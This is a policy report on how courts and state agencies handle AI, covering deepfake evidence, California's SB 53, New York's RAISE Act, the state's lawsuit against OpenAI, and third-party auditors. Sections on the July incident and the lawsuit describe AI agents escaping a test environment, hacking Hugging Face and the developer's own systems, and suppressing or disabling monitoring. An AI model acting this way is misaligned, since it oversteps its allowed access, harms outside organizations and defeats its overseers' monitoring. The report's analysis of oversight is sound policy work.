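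*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, was one of the first known cases in which a judge caught a party passing off a deepfake as real evidence. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, submitted a video of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's face was fuzzy, her voice was flat, and she twitched and repeated her expressions every few seconds. In September 2025 the judge dismissed the entire case as punishment. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected AI but not proved it. She refused in November.

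Kolakowski did not need an expert because the fake was crude. Current software makes few of those mistakes, so a judge who looks for twitches will miss most new fakes and may start to distrust real videos of nervous people. Courts have better methods that predate AI. A judge can order the supposed witness to appear in person, ask for the original file and the device that recorded it, and compare the recording with phone records or footage from other cameras.

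People can also falsely claim that real evidence is fake. In a California suit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that Elon Musk had made recorded remarks about the company's driver assistance software, suggesting that the recordings could be deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called this argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for their public statements, and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

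Louisiana passed the first broad state law on the problem in 2025. Since that August, lawyers there have had to use "reasonable diligence" to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A careful lawyer might request the original file and ask how the client got it. But the law doesn't define how much checking is enough, and small firms cannot easily afford a forensic examiner. A duty on lawyers would not have helped in *Mendones*, where the plaintiffs represented themselves.

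A federal committee has drafted two changes to the rules of evidence. One, proposed Rule 707, covers output from AI and other software, such as a program's estimate of a car's speed, when a party offers it without an expert witness. Judges would have to apply the standard for expert testimony to this output, except when it comes from simple scientific instruments. The committee voted 8–1 to seek public comment, with the Justice Department opposed, and the comment period closed in February 2026. Under the normal schedule for federal rules, Rule 707 could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, if every later body approves it.

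The other draft, an addition to Rule 901, deals with suspected deepfakes. Someone who claims that an item is an AI fake would first have to offer enough evidence to support the claim. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the item was more likely than not genuine. The first step is meant to keep lawyers from challenging every recording as a deepfake, but it could be hard for a poor defendant who knows that a recording is false and cannot pay an examiner. In 2025 the committee decided to hold this draft in reserve instead of publishing it, partly because courts had seen so few deepfakes. Most states model their evidence rules on the federal ones, but they must adopt changes themselves and can do so before the federal committee acts.

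### Training and confidence

The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state judiciaries, has published short reference cards for judges on AI-generated evidence, covering both evidence that a party admits is AI-generated and evidence that a party passes off as real. For suspected fakes, the cards direct judges to ask where a file came from, who has had access to it, whether anyone has altered it and whether other evidence supports it. A judge can ask these questions without knowing how a model works, but the answers help only if she can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

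In a 2025 survey of state courts by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, 75 percent of respondents said their court had provided no AI training, and 70 percent said it did not let employees use AI tools for court business. The questions were mostly about using AI at work, so the answers are weak evidence of how well judges can assess a disputed video. The latest *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies publish for federal judges, includes a guide to AI, and state judges can read it for free.

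Judges' confidence is a poor guide to what they understand. A 2001 study by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges about the standards for scientific evidence. Nine in ten agreed that judges should screen such evidence, but only 4 percent clearly understood error rates, which are what a judge most needs to understand about a deepfake detector or a hiring model. Many of those judges have since retired, and law schools may teach statistics better now, but no comparable survey has tested judges' understanding of AI.

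### Specialist judges

Some people would address these problems by sending AI cases to specialist judges. States already do this with other complex disputes: Delaware's Court of Chancery hears corporate cases, and Maryland's trial courts have had a special track for business and technology cases since 2003. A judge who handled ten algorithm cases a year would learn which documents to demand and which expert arguments are nonsense. Companies would also get more consistent rulings.

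A state would struggle to find enough cases for a judge who specialized in AI. Few state AI laws have led to a contested lawsuit, and most AI questions in state courts come up in evictions, divorces and murder trials, which other judges would still have to hear. Companies would also find it easier to influence appointments to a small bench. A specialist state judge would not have changed the cases against California, Minnesota and Colorado, because the plaintiffs sued in federal court, where the state has no say in which judge it gets. Those cases were decided mostly on free speech, federal law and delay, which general judges understand well.

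Giving general judges technical help when they need it would be cheaper. A state's courts could hire one technologist to share among all their trial judges at a salary of $137,066, which is what Texas estimated for a programmer in its attorney general's office. Private advice would be unfair because neither side could correct a mistake, so the judge would have to put her questions in writing, share the answers with both sides, and let their experts respond before she ruled.

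## State oversight of frontier AI developers

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a state can list every business its frontier law covers, which no agency could do for employers that use hiring software. But these companies know far more about their own models than any state official does. To address this, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require developers to document how they handle severe risks. State employees then have to read the documents and decide whether to act on them.

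### What developers must write

Both laws put most of their duties on large developers, those above both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold. A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The two states require identical frameworks, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model it uses internally will evade the company's oversight. A catastrophe means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

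Neither state sets a minimum quality for the framework. *Senate Third Reading, SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a legislative staff analysis written shortly before the final vote, describes the approach as "very light-touch." A company has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but it chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. A weak framework can therefore be legal, and a company can owe a penalty for failing to follow a more ambitious one.

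California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York's go to the new Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| Document | California | New York | What officials do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | On the developer's website | Same | Attorney general can sue if the developer breaks it |
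| Transparency report on a new model | On the developer's website by the release date | Same | Attorney general can sue if it is missing or false |
| Summary of risks from internal use | To Cal OES, confidentially, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | To DIGIT, confidentially, every three months | Staff read it |
| Critical safety incident report | To Cal OES within 15 days | To DIGIT within 72 hours | Staff review it and prepare an anonymized annual report |
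| Warning of imminent danger to life | To the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours | Same | The authority responds |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | To DIGIT every two years | Office publishes a list of filers |

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts its legislature originally passed. The smallest company that counts as large takes in about $500 million a year, so a $1 million penalty would equal about 17 hours of its revenue.

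The two deadlines can produce very different reports. If a developer realizes at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, that it has had a critical safety incident, it must report to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by March 16. The New York report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company may not know much more than that after three days, and business groups complained that even 15 days might be too short to learn all the facts. A quick report is useful mainly if the state office has someone free to call the company that afternoon and ask what happened.

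### Two positions in California

Cal OES coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes and oversees the 911 system. It also runs the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so it has experience receiving urgent reports about computer security. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed $618,000 a year and two of the office's 1,914 positions for its work on SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee. The money would fund a system for reporting incidents and a confidential one for submitting risk summaries.

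The same list of new duties included three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan pet rescues during evacuations. The comparison gives a sense of the scale, though it is a little unfair because California has hundreds of cities and very few frontier developers.

Legislators had little idea what the office would cost. The Assembly's analysis included only a guess that it might need "low millions of dollars annually." The administration later explained that estimates made while the bill was before the legislature left out the office's costs because of late amendments. One of those amendments, in September 2025, made the office responsible for handling the confidential risk summaries.

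The budget request also came late. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but the proposed positions were for the fiscal year beginning July 1, so the office had to manage with existing staff for six months.

Two people can probably read all the summaries that developers send. If eight large developers each send one every three months, an employee who spends two days on each would finish the year's 32 summaries in about three months. Some developers may send fewer, because the statute lets a developer set a different "reasonable schedule," a clause repeated on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Investigating what the summaries describe would take much longer, and the attorney general is responsible for enforcement.

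The attorney general's eight proposed positions would cost far more than the Assembly's minimum estimate of "low hundreds of thousands of dollars." Together, the two offices would have ten positions and $2.8 million to carry out the law.

Starting in 2027, a third body, the Department of Technology, must advise legislators each year on whether the law still covers the right companies. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final version, the department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

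Trade groups raised a different staffing problem during the debate. Cal OES would hold confidential descriptions of risks inside the most advanced AI companies, which foreign governments and criminals would want to read. It would need security staff to protect those files even if few employees reviewed them.

### Two new offices in New York

Governor Kathy Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026, a little over three months before enforcement was due to begin. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state planned to start registering developers in November.

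His background suits the office's first job, which is mostly paperwork. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, and every company must give three contacts. DIGIT will therefore know whom to call about an incident, which is very useful in the first 72 hours.

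Developers also pay for the program through an assessment that the state divides among them. If DIGIT cost $5 million a year and eight developers split it equally, each would pay $625,000, which is 0.125 percent of revenue for the smallest of them. The Department of Financial Services already pays for much of its supervision of banks and insurers this way, and its cybersecurity rules have long required those companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. California's program depends on the state's general budget, so it competes with schools and prisons for money every year.

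An office funded by fees from eight companies will face objections from all eight whenever it tries to expand. The penalty for not filing is also small, at $1,000 a day plus the unpaid assessment.

Attorney General Letitia James announced the state's other new body, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), on November 17. The unit is part of her office and will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) names its head, Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, but gives no headcount or budget. The unit will also work on privacy, cybersecurity, scams and online safety. It will help enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images, draft policy proposals, and provide technical expertise for the office's other investigations.

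The new unit has a lot to cover. Chatbot and deepfake cases have identifiable victims and will probably take up most of its time unless a frontier developer has a public disaster. Its frontier work is likely to start with a tip from inside a company. James's office publicized a portal for tech workers to report dangerous AI development. But the RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower protections, so a worker who used the portal would have to rely on the state's general employment law.

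### Compared with a national institute

A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. In 2023, Britain gave £100 million in initial funding to the task force that became its AI safety institute. California's proposed $2.8 million is about 3 percent of the proposed federal amount.

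Most of that gap exists because the jobs differ. A national institute hires machine learning researchers, buys computing power, negotiates access to unreleased models and tests whether they can be made to do dangerous things. California's money would mainly pay for people to receive reports and bring lawsuits. Ten positions may be enough for that, at least until a company disputes the facts.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates a public laboratory where officials could rerun a developer's tests. If legislators fund the work, SB 53 provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research that could include safety testing. State officials estimated that planning would cost $2.5 million, nearly as much as everything else the state proposed to spend on the law. Safety testing on the cluster would also require staff who know how to test frontier models.

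### Why the July incident went unreported

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public learned of the break-in from OpenAI's announcement on July 21. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that it fell short of the threshold for a report under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), though many people had assumed the law was meant for such events. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, and none of those triggered the law either.

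SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, concluded in a commentary that none of these three applied and that the fourth was doubtful.

The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." Applying this to the July incident requires deciding whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply found a weakness in its controls. Because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, it also requires deciding whether such a test is "designed to elicit" an escape. There is no agreed way to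 measure how much the incident raised the risk of a catastrophe.

The developer first decides whether an incident must be reported. Cal OES can disagree with a decision not to file, but only if it hears about the incident from someone else. Employers in New York City decide in much the same way whether the city's hiring law covers them.

The gap resulted partly from legislators' choice in September 2025 to narrow some of the incident categories to events that actually cause harm. SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed, would have counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as an incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The July incident would have had a better chance of qualifying under that wording. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said that Newsom should have signed the original.

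A month after the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would count an incident as serious if a model could get past another organization's security and compromise the organization's confidential information.

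OpenAI's request is useful and probably comes from engineers who understand what went wrong, but its definition might not cover attacks on a developer's own systems. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges that the company's agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Such an attack need not put another organization's information at risk, yet a developer losing control of its own systems is arguably the more alarming event. OpenAI did separately propose stronger protection against models that circumvent internal controls, but a legislator's aide with some knowledge of computer security would notice that a duty to protect systems is different from a duty to report attacks on them.

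### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta did not need SB 53 to investigate OpenAI. His office announced a formal investigation in September and served the company with an investigative subpoena on September 30 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued 47 days later, on November 16.

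The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general consumer protection statute, and the public nuisance law, which deals with interference with rights that a whole community shares. It does not cite SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

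Much of this is an ordinary deception case, which lawyers can build from OpenAI's published account and the work of outside investigators. The allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" is harder to prove. The state will need experts who can explain what a competent laboratory would have done to contain such models in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI will easily find experts who disagree.

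The state could have brought a claim under SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its published framework, because it alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Bonta may have had practical reasons not to. He would have to show that those policies were in the published framework, and SB 53 mainly offers penalties. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which the older laws allow.

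The penalties under those older laws are small, at most $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the total would be at most $400,000. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who relied on a misleading statement, a single defendant could owe $2.5 billion.

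California says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap does not prove concealment, because many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, such as an agent reaching a website it was supposed to avoid, and a company might reasonably publish only the serious ones. But the state cannot judge how serious they were without the records, and it alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications.

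OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the allegations. Before Bonta's suit, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to users.

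The state has shown more capacity in this case than it did with the law's reporting system. The office moved from a public incident to a detailed complaint in under four months. Eight of its lawyers appear on the complaint, compared with one on the order in the election deepfake dispute. The office also got the company to admit to a number that nobody outside it had known.

By their own account, they could not get the full list of incidents. A technologist could have helped to write a narrower demand, such as one for every alert from a particular monitoring system between two dates, which is harder to answer with a blog post. The office may well have made such demands. A judge can enforce a subpoena that a company resists, and suing gives the state access to discovery, the court-supervised exchange of evidence, so the refusal may turn out to be temporary.

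The case could then take years. Public nuisance suits in particular tend to be slow. One that California cities and counties brought against lead paint makers lasted from 2000 to 2019.

### Eighteen months and five doublings

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

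At that rate, the length of task that models can handle doubles five times in 18 months (18 ÷ 3.6), a 32-fold increase. If a model could handle a one-hour task when the bill passed, its successor would be able to handle a 32-hour task when the law took effect. METR's measurements roughly match this, rising from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, though METR used harder tasks for the later figure.

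Statutory provisions that depend on what models could do when legislators wrote them may become outdated. People who drafted incident categories in 2025 were thinking about models that worked alone for an hour or so, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days.

The growth in task length is much weaker evidence about state governments, because longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous and a duty to publish a safety framework works the same way whatever the model can do. Much of the 18 months went to bargaining between the governor and the sponsors and to a grace period for developers to prepare, not to learning about AI. California's SB 53 passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, less than four months later, or about one doubling of task length. It still did not cover the July incident because of its wording.

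Enforcement is slower still. If the OpenAI case took three years, as Bonta's office expects its gambling cases to, and the trend held, the case would span ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000. Forecasts that far ahead are unreliable, but a court order that specified the monitoring tools of 2026 would be useless by the end of the case. The state would do better to ask for terms that describe a result, such as regular independent attempts to break out of the test environment.

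### Whether disclosure needs less expertise

Under a licensing law, officials would have to decide before each release whether a model was safe enough to sell. They would need people who could judge the company's tests quickly, because each week of delay would cost the developer money. If the state did the testing itself, it would also need computing power, secure facilities and researchers whom AI companies are trying to hire. A disclosure law is much cheaper to start because the developer does the testing and officials only have to read the results. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the bill formalized practices that leading companies already followed.

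A lack of technical capacity is also harder to notice under a disclosure law than under a licensing law. A licensing office that could not understand test results would have to stop approving models or approve them without being able to evaluate them, and either would draw complaints. An office that only collects reports can file ones it does not understand without anyone outside knowing.

Public documents partly make up for limited state capacity, because outsiders review them at no cost to the state. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its published framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group said the framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for such models, and that OpenAI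 had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked.

An attorney general who took up that complaint would need both legal and technical expertise. A lawyer could judge whether the framework's text supports OpenAI's interpretation. If it does, the case depends on whether the model could work independently for long periods. Settling that would require someone who knows which tests measure this ability and can determine whether OpenAI ran them or relied on indirect signs, and whether its testers gave the model enough time and the right tools to show what it could do.

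Watchdogs cannot read the summaries of risk from internal use, because they are confidential. In late amendments, legislators removed those assessments from the public disclosures and sent them to Cal OES. The July incident involved models that OpenAI had not released, so these summaries are the documents most likely to warn of the next one, but they are also the ones Cal OES will have the least outside help in reading. Cal OES's annual report will do little to fill the gap. According to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the report must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. There are also so few developers that even an anonymous incident may be easy to trace.

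One of those summaries might read, "During an evaluation, a model reached an external server. We ended the session, and no customer data was affected." A reader with no technical training would find that reassuring. A security analyst would ask who noticed the escape, because a company that learns of one from the victim has a monitoring problem. She would also ask how long the model had been outside, whether the logs were complete, and how many other sessions ran in the same environment. She would compare the summary with the company's published framework, too. If the company had promised to monitor all such tests and an outsider discovered the escape, it may have broken that framework, which would give the attorney general a case.

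A state official reviewing a developer's framework would have to know what the developer means by "monitor". METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions telling the models how to behave, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). A framework that promises continuous monitoring could mean monitoring by engineers or by another model, and either may miss things the other would catch.

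Asking these questions doesn't require the ability to build a frontier model. An experienced security investigator could ask most of them after some months of study, and Cal OES already employs people in that field. The difficulty is giving one of them the time to do this work and the authority to demand answers.

California may soon need more technical capacity. Two days after the lawsuit, the governor's office released next steps toward mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). To enforce a standard, officials have to judge whether a safeguard is adequate, and what counts as adequate changes with every generation of models. Newsom's recent proposals include a "kill switch" for shutting down a model, and Hochul has said that New York could look at one too. An inspector who saw the switch stop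 a well-behaved model would learn little about whether it would stop a model like the ones OpenAI described in October, which had learned to suppress monitoring alerts and turn the monitoring off.

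## Using outside auditors and experts

A state that cannot hire enough engineers can rely on outside engineers. Texas does this by paying private law firms on contingency, and New York City does it by requiring employers to buy bias audits. California went further on September 9, 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under these laws, private organizations that the state finds qualified will assess AI systems.

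A private assessor can charge AI companies enough to pay the salaries AI experts expect, which a state agency can't do. The state also only has to understand a limited number of assessors instead of every new model. Experts convened by the governor wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 813 carries out one of the report's main recommendations, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill.

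### How California's system will work

Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's Department of Technology, will designate private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses.

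The law sets no passing grade and does not specify which risks an IVO must look for. An earlier version listed several risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act on their own.

A laboratory might hire an IVO to test, before release, whether a model can be made to help with a bioweapon or break out of its test environment. SB 813 does not require anyone to publish the IVO's report on those tests or send it to the state. The IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, but only on its methods, its governance and funding, and changes to its application, so officials could know how the IVO works without knowing what it found.

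Participation is voluntary. A developer that takes part can tell customers that a state-recognized expert has examined its model, and it gets a modest advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from the model, an audit done under a standard the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge would probably have let the developer present a serious outside audit even without this rule. The audit could also hurt the developer if it contained a warning that the developer ignored.

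AB 1405 covers everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. The agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. Auditors will pay an annual fee, print their registration number on advertisements and give each client a signed statement that the audit followed the law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website.

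The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for violations and refer the case to the attorney general. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must cover misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because an IVO may hold a developer's secrets. If the agency finds that a licensed accountant has broken the registry law, it notifies the state's Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

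The two laws leave it unclear whether a laboratory that only tests models for dangerous abilities can be an IVO. An IVO must be an "AI auditor," which SB 813 defines as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Such a laboratory doesn't do those audits. Another clause suggests that legislators meant to let it qualify, and the agency will have to settle the question in its criteria.

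### From a commission to an agency

Legislators changed their minds several times about who should run the system, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

| Version of SB 813 | Who designates the private bodies | Who sets the standards | Developer's advantage in a lawsuit | Fees in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Attorney general | Each private body, under a plan it submits | Courts presume it took reasonable care unless the injured person shows otherwise | Yes |
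| July 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency | A seven-member commission | Audit is relevant evidence | No |
| Enacted | Government Operations Agency | Applicants propose methods, and the agency considers existing standards | Audit is relevant evidence | No |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, describes the July version of the bill. The bill would have created the California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. With the committee's amendments, the governor would have appointed four of the seven members and legislative leaders two, and the attorney general or a deputy would have held the remaining seat. The commission would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond what the law required.

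The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards in health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. The committee suggested giving the commission more staff or having working groups draft the standards.

By the end of August, legislators had dropped the commission and both tiers of standards but kept the working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Senate passed an earlier version 31–7 and the final version 37–0.

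The change answered the chamber's objection by removing the job of writing standards rather than finding people who could do it. It also weakened a feature that supporters had praised. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, had told the committee that a standing body would set and update standards while private organizations applied them. Under the enacted law, an applicant proposes its own methods and the agency decides whether they are good enough.

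### Cost and schedule

The only cost estimate comes from the Government Operations Agency, for AB 1405 as it stood in July 2025. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on a registration and complaints system and an unspecified number of staff to run it, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Legislators later rewrote much of the bill, so the estimate is a rough guide at best. It is about two to four times what California proposed to spend on enforcing its frontier AI law.

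Fees may cover some of this. If fees from 50 registered auditors had to raise $5 million a year, each auditor would pay $100,000. A big accounting firm could easily afford that, but a university laboratory might decide to stop auditing. SB 813 includes no fee or appropriation, so choosing IVOs will compete with the agency's other duties.

California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on September 18, then moved up the deadlines for the IVO criteria, from January 2028 to May 1, 2027, and for the registry, from January 2029 to December 1, 2027. The order provides no money. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to meet both deadlines or abandon them.

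The order also asked whether the state should require large developers to have IVOs work inside their laboratories and verify their safety reports. Four outside experts advised on the answer, including Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. In November the administration recommended mandatory independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, under standards set by the state (Governor of California). Four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations, and Newsom said on December 1 that he would issue another order so that agencies could start preparing for them, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). California may therefore make verification mandatory before it approves its first verifier.

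Other states are considering similar systems. Virginia's legislature ordered a study of one in 2026, according to PolicyRisk, and Ohio has a bill.

### Judging the assessors

The state needs some expertise to choose experts. Suppose an applicant proposes to use 200 multiple-choice questions to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An official has to know that a model could do well on the questions and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization that supported both bills, thinks the state should set goals such as safety and accuracy, and accredited experts should verify whether systems meet them. That reduces the state's work, but someone still has to accredit the experts, and one experienced evaluator on the agency's staff would probably be more useful than a large budget for the registry.

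Developers will also choose and pay their own assessors. SB 813 bans tying payment to the result, but assessors will still want repeat business. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings of their own mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere. An IVO must disclose changes in its funding and can lose its status over a conflict of interest. But its annual reports need not include results, so the agency might not notice if an IVO approves every model it assesses.

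AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit became weaker. The 2025 version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit.

The largest recent example of outside verification shows how hard independence is to achieve. METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR needed about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used one of those models to read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents. The model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report,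 called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

METR planned to spend two days on the investigation but spent six. If a state had to pay for the credits, California's entire proposed $2.8 million budget for its frontier AI law would cover seven such investigations.

Few organizations can audit AI systems. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent." The same small group of people moves between governments, think tanks and AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing California's frontier AI law, lists 13 writers and five advisers. One writer has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

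Supporters reply that the field cannot grow until someone defines a qualified auditor. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected. Accountants could help relieve the shortage of auditors. They are good at checking whether a company followed its own procedures, which is most of what a compliance audit involves. Someone else has to test whether those procedures would contain a model trying to escape.

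Assessors also need access to the models, but SB 813 gives them no right to see anything. Its criteria refer to systems "in operation," which fits poorly with the unreleased models involved in the July break-in. A developer can grant access by contract, and has reason to if it wants its assessment taken seriously. Developers with the most to hide have the least reason to grant access, and they can choose not to hire an IVO. California legislators considered compulsory audits for frontier developers, starting in 2030, but cut them from SB 53 in response to opponents' concerns (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection).

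Illinois's frontier law gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need and requires developers to publish a summary of the findings. The attorney general can read the full report. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," but trade groups complain that no such standards exist for AI.

In June 2026 the European Union established a panel of 60 independent scientists who work for the regulator, the European Commission, instead of for the companies. The panel can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to demand a company's documents. A state could appoint a smaller panel cheaply, but it would need legal authority to obtain documents for the panel.

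### Whistleblowers

An engineer at an AI company may know more about its weaknesses than any auditor, and her help costs the state almost nothing. If she reports that her team switched off a monitoring system for nine days in June, the attorney general's lawyers, who might not otherwise have known the system existed, can demand the records for those days.

Companies can discourage whistleblowers by threatening their jobs or accusing them of revealing trade secrets. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report certain dangers or violations, but only if their work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who saw an alarming email would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

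In New York, tech workers who use the attorney general's reporting portal rely on the state's general whistleblower statute for protection. Since 2022 it has covered people, including former employees and some contractors, who reasonably believe their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers more kinds of workers than SB 53, though they are usually expected to try to tell the employer first.

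Federal law also protects someone who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official to report a suspected violation of the law. But much of what worries people about frontier AI is legal, so an engineer who thinks her company's tests are careless but knows of no rule against them takes a greater risk by sending documents to an official.

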